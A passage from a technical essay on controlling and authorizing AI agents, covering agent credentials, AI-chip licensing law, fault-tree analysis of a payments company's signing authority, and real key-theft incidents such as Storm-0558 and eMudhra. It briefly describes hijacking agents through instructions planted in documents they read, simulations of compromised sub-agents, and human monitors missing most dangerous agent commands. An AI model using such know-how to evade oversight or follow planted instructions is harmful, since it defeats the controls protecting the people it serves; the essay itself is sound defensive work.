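An authority can also let copies run but deny them credentials. In SAGA, a user has to register each new agent with the Provider before it can obtain keys to contact other agents. Macaroons are looser, since agent 4127 can give a sub-agent part of its permissions without asking anyone. If the payments company wanted to cap the number of agents, its payment service could accept only tokens obtained directly from the issuer, which could stop at 10,000 agents. Any further copy might run, but it couldn't pay anyone. However, the company couldn't add agents for a month-end rush while the issuer was down.

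Long before AI agents, engineers considered a similar problem with machines that copy themselves. In the 1990s Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, described a "broadcast architecture" for manufacturing with molecule-sized machines. Each machine would carry only what it needed to receive and follow instructions broadcast by a central computer, whereas a bacterium carries complete instructions for copying itself. Copying would stop if the broadcast stopped or a machine drifted out of range. The central computer is a single point of failure in both senses, because losing it would stop all copying and an attacker who took it over could send instructions to every machine.

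An agent that holds its own weights is like the bacterium. But many of today's agents are closer to Merkle's machines, because the software on the user's computer sends each request to a model on the provider's servers. A copy of that software is of little use without an account the provider accepts. The provider can stop all the copies that share an account by closing it, and an outage at the provider also stops them. The provider of a hosted model is therefore already, in effect, an authority over whether a company's agents run.

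### What exists and what the law may require

Companies already sell chips with some of the necessary technology. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point to Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. According to Petrie, Nvidia's H100 AI chip appears to have the main security features that offline licensing needs, although it may not have enough secure memory to record used licences.

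In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that developers could produce a robust version of the firmware in six months. A year later, O'Gara and colleagues still described research on licensing AI chips as "nascent". They left open how to verify licences across hundreds of thousands of chips, how much computation each licence should allow, and who should issue them. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues include offline licensing in a plan to let governments pause dangerous AI training. They acknowledge that some of the plan's mechanisms, particularly those that require changes to hardware, are not ready to deploy.

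In the United States, legislators have concentrated on finding smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted".

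The options include inspections, statements by companies, and signals that reveal a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. None of these would switch off a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements.

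The act was not yet law in early December 2026, but its prospects were good. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding it to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reports that this was the last approval the measure needed to join the package, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Another measure in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other sales of advanced chips. Those are export licences, which permit a company to sell a chip and are unrelated to the signed file that a chip would check before running.

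Nvidia also said on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their locations partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and that such estimates are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

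O'Gara and colleagues explain how response times can reveal a chip's location. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, because signals can't travel faster than light. If the result only goes into a report, a server failure leaves a gap in the records and the chip keeps working. But a government could later require chips to stop whenever they can't confirm they are in a permitted place, which would effectively make the servers a licensing authority. Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever ran them could shut down a particular chip by not answering it.

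## Finding the single points of failure

An authorization scheme can fail by allowing what it should forbid or by blocking what it should permit, and a safeguard against one failure may not prevent the other. A designer therefore has to look for weak points separately for each kind of failure. Fault tree analysis is a standard way to do this. Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis* traces the method to Bell Labs, where engineers used it in the 1960s to study a ballistic missile. US aviation and nuclear regulators now require it, according to *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024).

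The designer starts by listing everything the scheme needs, then draws a tree of causes for each kind of failure. Next, the designer finds the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of events that cause the failure. If a set has only one member, that member is a single point of failure.

### Listing what the scheme needs

The list should cover every key, service, person and supplier that could affect the outcome. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) provides a useful starting point. It describes a gateway that checks a signed permission for one exact action before passing the action on. The design's guarantees hold only if attackers can't tamper with many components, including the rules, the list of issuer keys that the gateway accepts, the service that issues permissions, the record of permissions already used, the gateway itself, and the service that supplies credentials for outside systems.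 The paper also calls for an inventory of every other route to the protected action, such as direct logins and old tokens.

At the payments company, the list would include the signing key and the hardware security module (HSM), a device that holds the key and signs with it without revealing it. It would also include the authority's server, the people who write the rules, the people who review large payments, the payment service, the service's list of trusted keys, and the company's bank login. For each entry, the designer should note who can change it and what it depends on.

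A diagram can show roles as separate even though they run in one process. He and Yu point out that these roles share the risk of a break-in. If the company runs its token issuer and its approval service as one program, for example, an attacker who takes over the program controls both.

### Two trees for the payments company

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) warns that a surprising number of analyses go wrong at the start because the analyst has defined the wrong failure. It also advises analysts to "think small" and look only for the immediate causes at each step. If no water comes out of a tap, either something has blocked the tap or no water is reaching it. An analyst who jumps straight to a burst main may overlook a closed valve between the main and the tap.

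Consider the company's payments above $10,000, each of which needs a token and a signed approval. In the first tree, a forbidden payment goes out if any one of these things happens:

- Someone bypasses the payment service, for instance with a stolen bank login.
- The payment service skips its checks because an attacker controls it.
- The payment service accepts an attacker's signatures because someone has added the attacker's key to its list of trusted keys.
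- The payment order carries both a token and an approval that pass the checks:
  - The token may come from an honest agent that has received a convincing false invoice, or from a thief who has the signing key.
  - The approval may come from a reviewer who is dishonest or mistaken, from an attacker who controls the authority's server, or from a thief who has the signing key.

In the second tree, a permitted payment fails if any one of these things happens:

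- The agent can't renew its token because the authority's server or the HSM is down.
- The agent can't get an approval because the server or the HSM is down, or because no reviewer is available.
- The payment service is down, or its list of trusted keys lacks the authority's current key.
- The bank is unreachable.

In the last branch of the first tree, a reviewer's bad decision is enough by itself to cause the fault. The branch also requires the agent to supply the token, but an honest agent will do so because processing invoices is its job. This reasoning follows the "No Miracles Rule" in the NASA handbook, under which analysts assume that a component works normally if its normal operation contributes to the fault.

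Stealing the signing key is also enough by itself. The thief doesn't need an honest agent's token, because in the company's starting design the same key signs both tokens and approvals. An analyst could easily miss this by writing "token key stolen" in one place and "approval key stolen" in another. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that giving one event two names makes a single failure look like a double one. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, an event with a 10% chance of happening is counted as two independent events that must both happen, so the estimate comes out at 1% instead of 10%.

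Every minimal cut set in the first tree has one member, so the company has six single points of failure for forbidden payments: the bank login, the payment service, the list of trusted keys, any one reviewer, the authority's server and the signing key.

Using separate keys for tokens and approvals would not shorten this list. A thief with only the token key would still need an approval, but a thief with only the approval key could submit a false invoice, let an honest agent supply the token, and forge the approval. Requiring two reviewers would take the single reviewer off the list, but it might not help much, because a cut set with two members is reassuring only if the events in it are unlikely. In Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If two reviewers did no better and worked independently, about 75% of dangerous commands would get past both.

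Attacks need a different analysis from accidents. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) treats a minimal cut set as an attack plan, in which the attacker brings about each event in turn. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019) describes trees that combine component failures with attack steps. An engineer can estimate how often a server crashes from its past record, but an attacker will pick whichever cut set is easiest to carry out. Multiplying the probabilities of two key thefts can also understate the risk if the same trick would obtain both keys.

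### When a spare helps in one tree and hurts in the other

Suppose the company buys a second HSM and puts a copy of the signing key in it. Now both HSMs have to fail before payments stop, so neither is a single point of failure in the second tree. In the first tree, however, the second HSM gives thieves another target, because a thief who extracts the key from either one can forge approvals.

The NASA handbook works through a similar case with two valves side by side. Either valve can start the flow, but both must close to stop it. The system has to open and close twice. Each time, a valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to open and a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing to close. The two valves will almost never both fail to open. But each valve has to close twice, and a failure in any of those four closings is a system failure, so the system has about an 8 in 10,000 chance of failing. A single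 valve would have about a 6 in 10,000 chance, so adding the second valve makes the system less reliable.

If two separate authorities must sign every large payment, a thief needs both keys, but an outage at either authority stops the payment. Accepting signatures from any two of three authorities can help against both theft and outages, but the payments company's payment service still has to count the signatures, so it would remain a single point of failure. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* notes that an attacker can defeat a voting system by faking enough votes or by tampering with the component that counts them.

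### Hours of downtime and the reach of a stolen key

Each large payment needs the authority's server, the HSM and the payment service. Suppose they are available 99.9%, 99.9% and 99.95% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are working 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.9995, or about 99.75%, of the time. That leaves about 22 hours of downtime a year, which is roughly the sum of the services' separate downtimes (8.8, 8.8 and 4.4 hours) because their outages rarely overlap.

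Whether 22 hours is acceptable depends on how the company defined the failure. If a supplier can wait an hour for its money, the second tree should include only outages longer than an hour.

For the first tree, the likelihood of a theft is hard to estimate, but its possible reach is easy to calculate. It is the number of agents the stolen item can impersonate, times the number of actions each agent takes per minute, times the number of minutes before verifiers stop accepting the item. If 10,000 agents each take one action a minute, an hour's use of the signing key covers 600,000 actions, compared with 60 for an hour's use of one agent's own key and token.

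The figure of 600,000 applies if the thief keeps to the agents' usual pace to avoid notice. A thief in a hurry could go as fast as the payment service allows.

This calculation shows where a change would help most. If the company takes a day to notice the theft, the stolen key's reach grows to 14.4 million actions. If the company gives each group of 1,000 agents a separate signing key, which the payment service accepts only for that group, one stolen key reaches 60,000 actions an hour.

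A designer should do the same calculation for every entry on the list, including those that issue nothing. For example, Otsuka and colleagues warn that when one MCP server provides many tools, an attacker who breaks into it gains the permissions of every tool.

### Dependencies that reviewers miss

Spares protect against an outage only if they fail for different reasons. Two authority servers that are each available 99.9% of the time would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year if their failures were independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues show how much such estimates depend on independence. If three components each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing independently, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the chance rises to about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. With the same 1%, the company's two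 servers would be down together for more than five minutes a year. That 1% is probably optimistic for two servers that run the same software, since a bad update could crash both.

A shared cloud provider is another common cause, and it may be several contracts away. Cloudflare's Access service checks people's logins before they reach a company's applications. On 12 June 2025, during an incident that lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes, it rejected every login that relied on a user's identity. Cloudflare (2025) traced the incident to a storage service that Access and many other Cloudflare products used, part of which was run by an outside cloud provider.

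Cloudflare had seen the risk. *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) explains that the company had moved to a single storage provider earlier that year to simplify its systems, and intended this to be temporary. A customer that relied on Access might never have dealt with that provider, and would have had to ask Cloudflare to find out about the dependency.

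Access had trouble again on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) reported that none of the users whose logins failed reached the application they wanted. These failures belong in the second tree because they kept out people the service should have admitted, but didn't let anyone in unchecked.

Software updates can cause failures in both trees. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes applications' requests to language models. On 24 March 2026, two compromised versions of it appeared on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, report in *Security Townhall Updates* that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites an outside estimate of about 47,000 downloads, although that estimate gives the time online as three hours.

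METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026) quotes a statement in which LiteLLM said it believed the attack had come through Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version were not affected because it specified the exact version of every component. Six days after the attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean release from a rebuilt process with isolated environments.

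An authorization scheme can inherit this kind of risk. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a commercial gateway that controls agents' access to tools and is built on components such as LiteLLM. The paper doesn't report that the March attack affected the gateway. But a full list of the gateway's dependencies would have to include LiteLLM and the scanner that LiteLLM used.

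The list of trusted keys needs as much protection as the signing key. In KedgeFlow's test version, the gateway reads the list of accepted issuer keys from its startup configuration. Anyone who can edit such a configuration can add their own key and sign permissions that the gateway will accept, without stealing the existing signing key. The payments company might keep its signing key in an HSM but leave the list in an ordinary file that dozens of engineers can change.

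Reviewers can also overlook the account-recovery desk, because it serves the whole company and doesn't appear on a diagram of the authority. Suppose an administrator needs a password and a physical security key to log in to the authority's server. People lose security keys, so someone on the desk can reset both. An impostor who persuades that person to reset them can log in as the administrator and have the HSM sign false approvals. The forbidden payment then goes out even though the signing key never leaves the HSM. Reviewers can find such people by asking who can reset or replace each item on the list.

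### Analyses that assume a sound authority

Published security analyses may not reveal these weak points, because many assume the authority is sound. Dantuluri and Sundi tested a broker, a service that checks an agent's permission before every tool call and issues narrower permissions to sub-agents. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker had taken over a sub-agent, in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. The attacker could take any of these actions when all the agents shared one broad token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker, all within the sub-agent's task. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens. But the threat model excludes compromise of the authorization infrastructure.

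The simulation still supports the conclusion that, if the broker is sound, a hijacked agent can't go beyond the task it was given, however many tools the company adds. That matters because attackers can hijack an agent just by putting instructions in a document it reads. The test with forged tokens is weaker evidence. A random forgery has almost no chance of passing a proper signature check, so the test shows little more than that the broker performs one.

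The study doesn't cover what happens if someone steals the broker's secret key. The thief could write valid tokens for all 8,100 actions, and so would have the same reach as with no broker. In a related test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also pass as the agent it belonged to. Dantuluri and Sundi attribute this to their assumption that the system identifies agents correctly. That is fair, but it makes the service that identifies agents another single point of failure.

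Other work limits its scope in similar ways. Kodathala writes, "A fully compromised gateway host defeats the design". *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cautions that its results don't show resilience to a compromise of the supporting security infrastructure. The baseline in *Bounded Agents* (2026) lets an attacker fully control a sub-agent, a tool server or the agent that directs the others, but only one of them at a time. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) considers malicious insiders and stolen certificates, but it excludes keeping the system available under load and so leaves much of the second tree unexamined.

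Even a mathematical proof depends on such assumptions. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) credits SAGA with machine-checked proofs of secrecy and authentication, but Laws and colleagues found abuses by a dishonest Provider that those proofs don't rule out.

Lists of single points of failure also often omit the people who write the rules. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumed that the rules' author was honest and had specified them correctly. When He and Yu deliberately gave KedgeFlow an overly permissive policy, it authorized a harmful action even though its other checks were working.

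These assumptions are reasonable within each paper, because a study of hijacked agents has to hold something fixed, but a designer who relies on the paper still has to account for them. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend showing on the tree what lies at the boundary of the analysis and the state assumed for it. For an authorization scheme, that means restating each assumption as an event that would violate it. "The broker's secret key is safe" becomes "a thief obtains the broker's secret key", which is a minimal cut set with one member.

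## Keeping the signing key from being stolen

As long as the payment service trusts one signing key, anyone who steals it can pay anyone. The company can make the key harder to steal and limit what a stolen key can authorize and for how long. CAs and large software companies have standard practices for both, and several thefts and near-thefts show where those practices fail.

### The usual protections

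An ordinary server holds the signing key in memory whenever it signs something, so an intruder on the server can copy the key. A hardware security module (HSM) keeps the key inside its own case and gives the server only signatures. An intruder who controls the server can still request signatures, but only until the company regains control. Someone with a copy of the key could go on signing from anywhere even after that. An HSM can easily keep up with the payments company's roughly three new tokens a second.

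HSMs break, so the company also needs a backup HSM. To move the signing key safely, the first HSM wraps it, which means encrypting it with another key that only the second HSM can use. The signing key should never be readable during the move.

CAs keep their most important key, the root, in an HSM with no network connection. They use it only to sign certificates for intermediate CAs, which use their own keys for daily signing. If someone steals an intermediate's key, the CA can revoke that intermediate and use the root to certify a replacement, and browsers can keep the root key they already have.

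CAs create these keys in a key ceremony, in which several people follow a written script in a secure room while an auditor watches or a camera films them. The records should show that nobody copied the private key and that the right public key went into the certificate.

Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), a NIST guideline, adds that an organization should use each key for only one purpose and should generally replace a private signing key after one to three years. Regular replacement, or rotation, limits the damage from a theft that nobody has noticed.

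### Storm-0558 and the key from 2016

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, linked the group to China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. State Department staff discovered the intrusion using an alert they had written themselves and detailed logs that Microsoft sold as an extra.

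Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Outlook.com mail, so it should not have given access to government mail. But in 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts in one place, so that applications could serve both. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the mail system switched to this shared list in 2022. Its developers wrongly assumed that a library checked which kind of account each key was for, so the system accepted a consumer key's signature on a token for a government mailbox.

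Microsoft had followed the rule about separate keys for separate purposes, but its verifier didn't enforce the separation. The payments company could make the same mistake if it gave each group of 1,000 agents its own signing key. A stolen key would be limited to 60,000 actions an hour only if the payment service rejected any token signed with a different group's key. Without that check, each of the ten keys would work for all 10,000 agents, and thieves would have ten keys to target instead of one.

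The key also still worked in 2023, more than two years after its planned retirement in March 2021. Microsoft rotated its consumer keys by hand. After that process led to a major cloud outage in 2021, it stopped rotating them altogether to avoid blocking legitimate logins again. It also had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. If Microsoft had retired the key on time and its services had stopped accepting it, the forged tokens would have failed, however the group had obtained the key.

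Nobody outside the group is known to have learned how it got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft published a theory that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, that the record of its memory had included the key by mistake, and that the group had later found the record through an engineer's account. But Microsoft had never found a crash record that contained the key. It admitted to the Board in November 2023 that its published account was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 2024. By then it had considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when it was created and a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. The Board concluded that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the key was stolen.

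Rotation would have worked against any of these thefts, provided the thief couldn't also steal the next key. An HSM would have helped against some of them, including theft from a crash record. In a September 2024 progress report on its Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft said it now used HSMs to create, store and automatically rotate the keys for both consumer and business tokens.

### eMudhra's one-byte keys

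An HSM does not protect a signing key that is easy to guess. On 17 October 2026, a researcher known only as Wayne sent browser makers a message signed with the private keys of eight intermediate CAs that belonged to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Anyone with one of the keys for website certificates could impersonate any website, according to Mozilla engineer Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), which includes the signatures as proof.

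Wayne didn't need to break into eMudhra, because anyone could work out the private keys from its public certificates. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) explains why, using the company's incident report. At a key ceremony on 30 April 2025, eMudhra generated 16 keys on one manufacturer's HSMs, intending to move them to another manufacturer's HSMs at its US and European sites. Few methods exist for moving keys between different manufacturers' devices, so eMudhra's staff wrote a Python script to wrap and unwrap each key.

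The staff had approval to switch off the source HSM's certified security mode for that day's transfer, which was a practice run. After the run, the script copied each private key from the HSM into the ceremony computer's memory and rebuilt the key from the copy. For eight keys, a faulty line of code kept only the first byte. The rebuilt keys had almost the same labels as the originals, and the weak versions went forward for certification.

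A byte has 256 possible values, and zero isn't a valid key, so each weak key was a number from 1 to 255. A proper key of this type usually has more than 75 digits. Calculating a public key from a private one is easy, so an attacker could do this for all 255 numbers and see which result matched the certificate. The Hacker News recovered all eight keys this way, and they ranged from 4 to 237.

The usual test of a new key is to sign something and check the signature. The weak keys passed this test because their signatures were valid. Nobody compared the public keys in the certificates with those the HSM had originally generated, and nobody noticed the fault during two audit cycles.

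An early warning had come on 5 June 2025, when six of eMudhra's revocation lists had signatures from the wrong private keys, according to an incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025). The company re-signed the lists with the weak keys, which matched its certificates. This cleared the error but left the cause in place. If the staff had asked why they had two different keys where there should have been one, they might have found the problem 16 months earlier.

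### What the offline root did and didn't protect

Chrome blocked the six intermediates for website certificates 100 minutes after its team received the report, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). Firefox took just under three hours. Neither browser needed an update or a restart, because both regularly download lists of certificates to reject. eMudhra revoked all eight intermediates the next day.

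Other software took longer to protect because many programs don't check whether a certificate has been revoked, so their developers had to release updates. As Jackson explained in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla removed eMudhra's root from the list of trusted certificates it supplies to other software. The removal protected programs that couldn't block the intermediates individually, though Firefox didn't need it.

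The root's own private key was sound. Because the key was kept offline, eMudhra could normally have replaced the intermediates and carried on, but that works only if verifiers can reject one intermediate without rejecting everything under the root. eMudhra (2026) reported that about 30,800 certificates, all belonging to one group of US customers, came under the affected root. The eight weak intermediates had issued no certificates, but the company still had to move these customers elsewhere.

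Chrome's team found no website certificates issued by the weak intermediates in the Certificate Transparency logs, the public records where major browsers require certificates to appear. This is good evidence that nobody had used the keys to get those browsers to accept fraudulent certificates before the block, but weak evidence about software that doesn't require logging.

### Eight more keys that might have leaked

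On 19 October eMudhra wrote that the script had handled the other eight keys from the ceremony differently and that they were unaffected. In November it found that the script had read these keys into the ceremony computer's memory too. Unlike the others, they were RSA keys, and the script hadn't shortened them. But parts of each private key had been readable outside the HSM, and the computer's logs and files couldn't reliably show what had happened to those parts. The Hacker News reports that the company also revoked the eight CAs that these keys belonged to, although there was no evidence that anyone had copied the keys.

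eMudhra gave the reason for the second revocation as "cessation of operation" instead of key compromise, and participants in the bug tracker's discussion asked why. The choice matters to anyone who has to decide whether to trust older signatures from these CAs. "Cessation of operation" suggests that the signatures are still reliable, while "key compromise" would warn that some might be forgeries.

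By then eMudhra had lost the browser makers' confidence. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) said the company had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the known weak keys. Chrome would reject new website certificates under eMudhra's remaining root after 16 November. Apple planned to remove that root on 30 November, and iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that Microsoft had also withdrawn trust. eMudhra (2026) had already announced in October that it would stop selling website certificates worldwide.

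eMudhra's own account suggests that it could have avoided most of this if it had been able to prove what happened in one room on one day. Its mathematics was sound and, according to the company, its HSMs worked correctly throughout. Wilson (2026) reviewed 141 incident reports about CAs from January and February 2026 and found that cryptographic weaknesses caused few of those problems either. Another participant in the discussion objected that reports about keys might go into a separate category that outsiders can't see. If so, the review may have missed some of the most serious cases, although the eMudhra report was public.

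### Keystone's shared key

Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that protect the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. A counterfeit wallet could steal the owner's money, so Keystone offers an online check. Its website shows an encrypted code, the wallet decrypts it with a key stored inside, and the owner types the result into the website. But the check used the same key in every wallet, so anyone with a copy of that key could build a counterfeit that passed.

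The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports how that happened. An attacker exploited a flaw in a third-party data monitoring tool on Keystone's website and obtained both customer records and the key. Keystone found the intrusion on 20 October and blocked the attacker. According to Harrison's *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak* (2026), the company first announced only that customers' shipping details had leaked. It disclosed the theft of the key two days later, on 26 October.

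The factory writes the key into memory that nobody can change afterwards. This prevents tampering, but Keystone also couldn't give existing wallets a new key, so it decided to destroy 18,835 unsold devices. Wallets that customers already own will keep the old key for as long as they last.

Keystone told customers that a wallet delivered before 20 October is genuine if it passes the check, while one that arrived later with the old key might be counterfeit. But 20 October is when Keystone discovered the intrusion, and the company hasn't said when the attacker first got in. If the theft happened weeks earlier, some counterfeits could have arrived before the cut-off. The stolen records also included buyers' names and addresses, which would help an attacker choose where to send counterfeits. Keystone has reported no counterfeit devices or thefts of cryptocurrency.

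Keystone could have limited the damage by giving each wallet its own private key and a certificate signed by Keystone at the factory. The website would then need only Keystone's public key to check a wallet, so a thief who broke into the website would find nothing that could make a counterfeit pass. Taking a wallet apart might reveal its private key, but Keystone could block that wallet alone. Keystone's signing key would still need strong protection, but it could stay at the factory, away from the internet.

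Petrie's licensing scheme for AI chips is safer than Keystone's check in this respect, because the chips hold only the regulator's public key, and a thief gains nothing by reading it. But if the manufacturer stored that key in permanent memory and someone later stole the matching private key, the chips would accept forged licences for as long as they were in use. Petrie avoids this by keeping the public key in firmware, where it can be replaced. The manufacturer's own firmware-signing key would be harder to replace, though, if the chip stored its public half permanently.

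### Stolen code-signing keys

Software developers sign their programs with a private key so that a computer can tell who made them and whether anyone has changed them. The best-known theft of such keys came to light in 2010 with Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes the case. The worm included a driver, a program that runs with deep access to Windows, with a valid signature from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. The CA, VeriSign, revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July 2010. The next day, researchers identified another Stuxnet driver, signed with a key belonging to JMicron, a second Taiwanese company.

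Realtek and JMicron had offices near each other, and Symantec's analysts suggested that someone might have physically entered both to steal the keys. Nobody has confirmed this. If the analysts were right, requiring signatures from both companies would have added little protection.

In February 2022, a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems and leaked two of its code-signing keys. The keys' certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but BleepingComputer's *Malware now using NVIDIA's stolen code signing certificates* (2022) reported that criminals were soon signing malicious programs with the keys and that Windows would still load drivers with these signatures. Windows made an exception for drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015, to keep old hardware working. As with Microsoft's consumer key, the expiry dates gave no protection because the verifier didn't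 enforce them.

In *Certified Malware*, Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş (2017) made the first systematic count of this kind of abuse. They found 325 signed malicious programs, 189 of which had valid signatures. The valid signatures came from 111 certificates, and most of the abuse they could classify involved stolen keys. In the other 136 programs, the signature didn't match the program, often because the attacker had copied it from legitimate software. Some antivirus programs could miss malware with even these signatures because they didn't check them properly.

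The problem has since appeared on a much larger scale. VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, reported in *Deception at Scale* (2022) that people had uploaded more than a million signed malicious files since January 2021, and that 87% of them had valid signatures. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because VirusTotal's includes many variants of the same malware and files signed with certificates that criminals had bought or obtained under false names.

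CAs and browser makers have responded by requiring developers to keep code-signing keys in hardware. According to SSL.com's *Updates & Announcements*, the last of that CA's certificates with keys in ordinary files would expire by June 2026. The hardware requirement should prevent thefts in which the attacker just copies a file. It doesn't stop malware on a developer's computer from using a hardware key while it is plugged in, or a criminal from setting up a company to obtain a certificate.

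### A key plan for the payments company

In the starting design, one key signs both tokens and approvals. The Storm-0558 attack is a reason to use separate keys and to test that the payment service enforces the separation. Before each software release, the company's engineers should send the service an approval signed with the token key, and a token for one group of agents signed with another group's key. The service should reject both. They need to repeat the test because Microsoft's flaw became dangerous only when its mail system changed where it got its keys.

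The company could rotate its token key every month without interrupting payments. It would first send the new public key to the payment service, confirm that the service had it, and only then start signing with the new private key. An hour later the last token from the old key would have expired, so the service could stop accepting that key. If anything went wrong before then, the issuer could go back to the old key. An alarm should sound if the service still accepts a key that is more than a month old. A thief who took a key unnoticed could then use it for a month at most, whereas Microsoft's key was seven years old when attackers used it against the State Department.

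eMudhra's trouble began when it tried to copy keys from one maker's HSMs to another's. The payments company could avoid this by generating a different key in each HSM and having the payment service accept both. If one HSM failed, the other could take over, and if one key leaked, the service could drop that key alone. A thief would still need only one of the two keys, but the same would be true of two copies of a single key.

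At each ceremony, the HSM should generate the private key with a setting that prevents anyone from exporting it in readable form. Witnesses should write down a digest of the public key as soon as the HSM creates it, and later compare it with the key on the payment service's list. That comparison would have exposed eMudhra's substitution. A program could also quickly test the first million possible private keys against the new public key, which would have caught all eight of eMudhra's weak keys. The company should keep these records because after an incident it may have to prove that its other keys are safe.

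The payments company also needs to know how quickly it can make its payment service reject a stolen key. If it took as long as Chrome's 100 minutes, a thief acting at the agents' usual pace could take 1 million actions. Dropping the key would also invalidate every honest agent's token. If an HSM can make 100 signatures a second, it could replace all 10,000 tokens in under two minutes, as long as the issuer's server could handle the requests. The company should rehearse dropping the key and replacing the tokens before an emergency.

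A regulator that licenses chips would find the change much harder. Suppose 20,000 chips each hold four unused licences when someone steals the regulator's key. The thief could put any licence number on a forgery, so the chips couldn't distinguish forged licences from genuine ones. They would have to stop accepting the old key, which would also cancel the 80,000 genuine licences, and the regulator would have to replace those before the chips ran out of licensed computation. It could prepare by creating a second key from the start, storing it offline in a different place, and having manufacturers put both public keys into every chip. After a theft, it could then immediately issue new licences with the second key. A smuggler could still refuse the update that disabled the first key.

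## Keeping the authority from signing for an attacker

An HSM signs whatever the authority's server sends it, so an attacker can get valid permissions without holding the key. The attacker can break into the issuing system and operate it, or get a fraudulent request past the people or process that approves requests, so that the authority signs it as if it were legitimate. An attacker can also bypass the authority by exploiting a verifier that accepts something it should reject, as Microsoft's mail system did when Storm-0558 presented tokens signed with a consumer key.

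Each attack route needs its own defences, because stricter checks on requests don't hinder an intruder who can skip them, and running the authority well doesn't protect against a faulty verifier.

### DigiNotar: an intruder runs the issuing system

DigiNotar issued certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for Dutch government services. Its CA servers and HSM stood in a secured room, on a part of the network with no direct connection to the internet. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the breach, reconstructs how an intruder reached them anyway.

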